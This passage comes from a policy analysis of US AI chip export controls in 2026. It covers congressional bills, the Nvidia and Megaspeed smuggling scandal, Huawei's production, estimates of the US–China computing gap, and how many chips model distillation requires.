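The AI Overwatch Act covers the same chips that the official accused DeepSeek of using, but it predates the accusation. Mast's committee approved the bill on 21 January, a month before the Reuters story, according to Roll Call (2026), which also reported opposition to it within the White House. BIS already barred exports of Blackwells to China, so the bill would add little to the law against smuggling. It would mainly prevent the administration from later allowing the sales, as Trump had considered doing in August 2025.

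Legislators also introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, before either claim. The committee voted on the Chip Security Act on 26 March, a month after the Reuters story, so a link between those two is more plausible. But Mast did not mention DeepSeek in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), where he spoke of "espionage, theft, and diversion" and of keeping chips from the Chinese military.

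Of the bills aimed at the February accusations, the Model Theft Act had won the most support in committee, but it fell behind the chip bills. In June Huizenga offered its full text as an extra division of a larger bill, apparently the defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed the act that month as a way to close a loophole in the chip controls. Five months later, the House chairmen left it off their list of bills they wanted in the defence package.

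### Huang's resignation and the November rule

The chairmen made that list on 12 November, the day Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had admitted to an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. According to news reports, the US government believes she spied for China. He later told Congress that he had not believed she was an intelligence asset and did not think he had given her confidential information.

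The Commerce Department had already begun investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry, ABC News reported. Huang has said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China.

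The Megaspeed scandal gave the chip bills' supporters a more dramatic argument than the DeepSeek claim had. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) called it "a prime example" of why Congress should pass the AI Overwatch, Chip Security, MATCH and Remote Access Security Acts. The chairmen cited neither February claim. Moolenaar told reporters that Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls, and that the affair cast "a whole new light" on the debate.

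Will DePue published his fingerprint study on the same day. BIS announced its new rule on remote access four days later, on 16 November. BIS could hardly have written such a complicated rule in four days, so the study probably did not prompt it. The bureau said the rule was meant to ensure that restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". ABC News cited Megaspeed and Huang's resignation as background to the rule. The scandal may have sped up the rule, though officials did not give that as a reason.

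The two House committees were also still using the distillation claim in their November 20 report on American companies' growing use of Chinese models. One of the report's five main findings is that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models"; none of the five is about smuggled chips. The committees drew partly on the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. Nine months after the two claims appeared together, Congress was still mostly handling them separately.

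### Huang before Congress

Nvidia soon reinstated Huang at Trump's urging, according to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Trump was backing Huang, the best-known advocate of chip sales to China, while members of Trump's own party were investigating him.

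On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. The committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Mast said if those answers were true, they showed "willful blindness". He also said Huang had "recanted" his position that there was little or no chip smuggling into China.

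Two days later, Huang publicly confirmed the change at a Senate Banking Committee hearing. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott. He still maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and had not knowingly sold to smugglers. In his written statement to the House, he repeated his argument that shutting American suppliers out of China could help Huawei grow.

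Huang's admission makes the official's claim about DeepSeek a little more plausible, because Nvidia had called The Information's account of smuggling far-fetched. But he was speaking of smuggling in general and didn't say that any chips were in DeepSeek's data centre.

The fingerprint study does not seem to have played a large part in either session. In his opening statement, Scott complained of smuggling, middlemen and Chinese developers' use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but mentioned neither DeepSeek nor the study (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Hendrix's summary of the senators' questions lists smuggling, Megaspeed and Alice Huang, and Curi's account of the House interview has a similar list. A member may have raised the study during those long sessions, but the chairmen talked to reporters about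 other things.

They wanted to know who had diverted chips, whether Nvidia had known, and what the government had told the company, and the study would not have helped them much with those questions. Official correspondence would be more useful. A Republican senator was demanding the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, according to Gioino (2026), in *Troubling and potentially telling*. The Banking Committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

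## Whether evasion argues for tighter export controls

By December 2026 even Jensen Huang accepted that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips into China, so the remaining argument was over how Washington should respond. McGuire and Khan think evasion shows that the controls hurt Chinese labs and need better enforcement. Critics can use the same facts to argue that the controls leak and mainly push Chinese labs towards Huawei, as Sacks and Huang feared.

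Evasion alone can't settle whether export controls should be tighter, because both supporters and opponents of tighter controls would expect it. If the controls are working, Chinese labs should be short of computing power despite smuggling and renting chips, and closing one of these routes should slow them for a long time. If the controls are mostly ineffective, the labs should have enough chips to keep up with American labs, soon find a new route when an old one closes, and do more of their work on Huawei's chips each year.

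### How far Chinese models trail

DeepSeek wrote in V4's technical paper that the model trails the best ones "by approximately 3 to 6 months". In the CFR article on V4's release, McGuire cited estimates that put the American lead over China at about seven months. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap felt larger than DeepSeek admitted. These estimates all compare released models, so they leave out any that American companies were holding back, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

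A lag of a few months fits either view, because nobody knows how far behind DeepSeek would be without the controls, or without the evasion. McGuire did make a testable prediction, that closing the loopholes would give the United States a lead "measured in years, not months".

*Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention in July for approaching the leading American systems despite the company's limited computing resources. But The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China had been decisive for K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), an article on a German news site. K3 therefore shows what a Chinese lab can do with American chips, which makes it weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears.

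V4's lag also had causes other than chips. The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported, in a piece translated by ChinaTalk, that DeepSeek had suffered a serious training failure in mid-2025 and had put off training a model to generate images and other media because it lacked computing power and cash. DeepSeek had also lost core researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi. It would probably have trailed somewhat even if it could have bought Blackwells freely.

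### The gap in computing power

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines this unit as a chip's peak speed on eight-bit numbers divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 or B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. The measure ignores software, so it probably makes Huawei's chips look better than they are.

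In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the size of one of China's largest AI data centres. The site belongs to Huawei and is in Inner Mongolia, where the official said DeepSeek's Blackwells were, though no public evidence connects the site to those chips. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much heat they could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips would have filled the buildings.

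They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were running at Horinger, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. The 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even at the top of that range Colossus 2 would have eight times as much computing power.

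The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, so a 14-fold gap would put China about 22 months behind if only the size of its largest data centre mattered. Its models trail by perhaps a third of that. Distillation, published research, efficient design and access to Nvidia chips could all help explain the difference, as could the fact that labs don't usually devote a whole site to one model.

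V4-Pro needed only a small part of the computing capacity of a site like Horinger. DePue's best estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells comes to 5,000 to 6,250 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what Huawei has there. So China probably had enough domestic chips, on paper, to train V4. DeepSeek seems to have used Blackwells because they were better for the job.

The shortage was more visible when DeepSeek served the finished model to customers. In a footnote to its announcement, which ChinaTalk translated, DeepSeek wrote that "constraints on high-end compute" limited V4-Pro's throughput, or how much work the service could handle. McGuire went further, writing that DeepSeek admitted it couldn't serve the model to most customers, a claim that isn't in the footnote. But a company that can't meet demand for its best model is plainly short of chips, which is good evidence that the controls are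 having an effect. Critics of the controls can also cite the footnote, because DeepSeek expected to cut V4-Pro's price significantly once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume.

### How many restricted chips reached China

The research firm SemiAnalysis, where Nanos and colleagues work, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. A rack of 72 Blackwell GB200s draws around 130 kilowatts and a server with eight Hopper H100s draws around 10, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 830,000 Blackwells or 1.2 million Hoppers. That is equivalent to between one and two million H100s.

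The estimate relies partly on private data. In public trade statistics, Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of such shipments in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy 27,500 servers, which would draw about 0.4 gigawatts if each held eight Blackwells. Public figures for 2026 therefore support roughly a quarter of the total, and the rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes that don't appear in these statistics.

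The table compares this estimate with other sources of computing power. The figures for Nvidia's and Huawei's output come from Epoch AI. The figure for remote access comes from the South China Morning Post, as reported by ServerNews, a Russian trade site.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China, all years | 1 to 2 million |
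| Foreign chips that China used remotely in 2026 | about 1 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |

If SemiAnalysis is right, more computing power has leaked into China than Huawei will produce in 2026, which is a serious failure of enforcement. But the leaked computing power is less than a tenth of what Nvidia makes in a year, so Chinese labs remain much worse supplied than their American competitors. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's total data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts. That total includes ordinary computing, so the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips are a much larger share of what AI labs can use than of the total.

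Sellers seem to have reacted quickly to the November rule on remote access and shipments to Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries in the region, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans. These reports suggest that stricter rules can close a route. But Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of restricted chips is re-export from the United States, which the new licence requirements for Southeast Asia would do little to stop.

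### Huawei's chips as a substitute

DeepSeek has worked hard to make its models run on Huawei's chips. According to ChinaTalk, it wrote some of V4's low-level code in TileLang, a programming language that can produce code for different makes of chip, instead of relying entirely on Nvidia's CUDA. In September it released tools it had developed with Huawei for programming Ascend chips, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

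On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said these chips were already handling substantial traffic from real users. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, and the system typically began replying in 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens a second.

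Those are good speeds, but the conditions were favourable. Flash is the smaller of DeepSeek's two models. The system had also already processed 97.2% of the input text and could reuse it, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. Each chip handled about 930,000 input tokens a second including the reused text, but only 26,000 without it. "Substantial" could mean a tenth of DeepSeek's traffic or nearly all of it. Still, DeepSeek was waiting for these chips in April and using them to serve customers by December, much as critics of the controls would predict.

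There is much less evidence of substitution in training. When V4 came out, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported that the most advanced Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. 36Kr partly blamed V4's delay on DeepSeek's effort to move its training software from Nvidia to Huawei. American controls may not have been the only cause of DeepSeek's push towards domestic chips, since McGuire wrote that it had reportedly optimised V4 for Huawei's chips at Beijing's direction.

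Other labs may have got further with domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which is consistent with the company using other chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, but thinks they could train on Chinese ones at extra cost.

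Huawei's limited production is the biggest obstacle to replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, but that together they will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, because Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

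A third of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Better enforcement against memory smuggling could therefore also limit Huawei's chip production, which critics of the controls tend to treat as something Washington can't affect. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research, concludes that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

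Huang was probably exaggerating when he claimed that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that he exaggerated by less than the American officials' estimate implied. Epoch estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, some of them with processors made in Taiwan, while the officials put the number at 200,000. Cottier and Bye's figures imply that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910Bs and 910Cs in total by the end of March 2026.

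The shortage of Huawei's chips also weakens the case for selling Nvidia's to China to hold Huawei back. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because Chinese demand exceeded supply. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, its sales won't change much whether or not Washington lets some of Nvidia's chips in. Controls could still help Huawei by letting it charge more and by persuading investors that its customers will stay. Huawei also hasn't given up on foreign customers. In December TechNode reported that Huawei's cloud business was taking an Ascend 950 computing service overseas.

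### The delays reported in November 2026

On 26 November Reuters, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that American companies' defences against distillation had slowed two Chinese labs and that the new chip rule could delay them further. The Business Times carried the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month. Two people said it was behind schedule, and one of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish training the model and release it by the end of the year, but the same person said the new limits on overseas computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to Reuters. It had released GLM-5.4, built on an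 existing model, three days before the story appeared.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would push Kimi K4 back to around the middle of 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, also relays Reuters' report that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed its work and that Google's and Meta's latest models were attractive substitutes. According to Reuters, Moonshot was also looking for more computing power in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Moonshot didn't immediately respond to a request for comment either.

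This is the most direct evidence so far of what happens when the routes close, but it is thin. The sources may have wanted to blame outsiders for a lab's own problems, or to make the new rule look harmful. But people close to a lab have little reason to invent a dependence on distillation, which is embarrassing and could bring sanctions.

Only one of the delays, GLM-5.5's, had happened. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why the model wasn't ready that month, and only one person attributed the delay to safeguards. The delay could instead be due to the model's size. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model underlying GLM-5.4, and a model that large is hard to train on any schedule. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast for a situation that may never arise, because the rule requires licences for large rentals but doesn't ban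 them.

Moonshot's response partly fits the critics' prediction, since it turned immediately to other companies' models and other countries' data centres. But it still expects to lose six months or more, which suggests those substitutes aren't good enough. The account therefore supports the view that controls are effective, at least against a lab that rents most of its computing power abroad. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

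Kevin Xu had predicted in Interconnected that an end to distillation would hurt independent labs such as Z.ai and Moonshot most, but only for a while, because a Chinese training-data industry would grow to meet the demand. If he is right, the two labs should recover during 2027.

### How many chips distillation needs

Anthropic argued that chip controls also limit distillation, because distillation at scale needs advanced chips. Collecting the outputs needs almost none, since the American company's chips do the work. Training on them does take chips, and the formula that DePue used for V4-Pro gives an idea of how many. For the exchanges that Anthropic counted in July, at 10,000 tokens each:

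6 × 49 billion active parameters × 121 billion tokens ≈ 3.6 × 10²² operations

One Blackwell running at DePue's assumed speed would take about 470 days to do that, so 100 would take about five days. The table gives the same calculation for the other amounts of text.

| Step | Tokens | Days of work for one Blackwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting outputs | any number | almost none |
| Training once on the exchanges reported in February | 1.5 billion | 6 |
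| Training once on the July exchanges | 121 billion | 470 |
| Training V4-Pro on its full text | 33 trillion | 128,000 |

Training once on even the July exchanges would add less than 0.4% to the cost of V4-Pro's main training, and training on them several times would add a percent or two. One pass would cost about $80,000 at $7.19 an hour, a recent rental price for a B300 that The Business Times quotes. The answers themselves would have cost up to $1.8 million at Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price for output, so collecting them may well have cost more than training on them.

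Memory sets a higher minimum number of chips than speed does. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter and the values used to update it. At that rate, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 26 terabytes, the memory of roughly 90 B300s or 140 GB200s. Anthropic's "minimum threshold of compute" for imitating Claude's answers may therefore be as low as one or two hundred chips.

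Reinforcement learning needs far more, because the lab's own chips have to generate every attempt. R1's 5.3 million attempts would have produced 53 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, and labs have greatly expanded this kind of training since. The lab also needs a strong model to start from, which accounts for the 128,000 days. So Anthropic is right that a lab needs many chips to build a competitive model with Claude's help, but the lab would need nearly all of them without Claude too.

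Chip controls could therefore make distillation less useful by leaving a lab with a weaker model to improve, but they could hardly prevent it. Under the November rule, a data centre abroad can rent about 300 GB200s or 200 B300s to Chinese companies without a licence, which is enough to train a model of V4-Pro's size on Claude's answers. To stop a lab from collecting those answers, American companies have to keep it off their services, as they were trying to do when GLM-5.5 fell behind.
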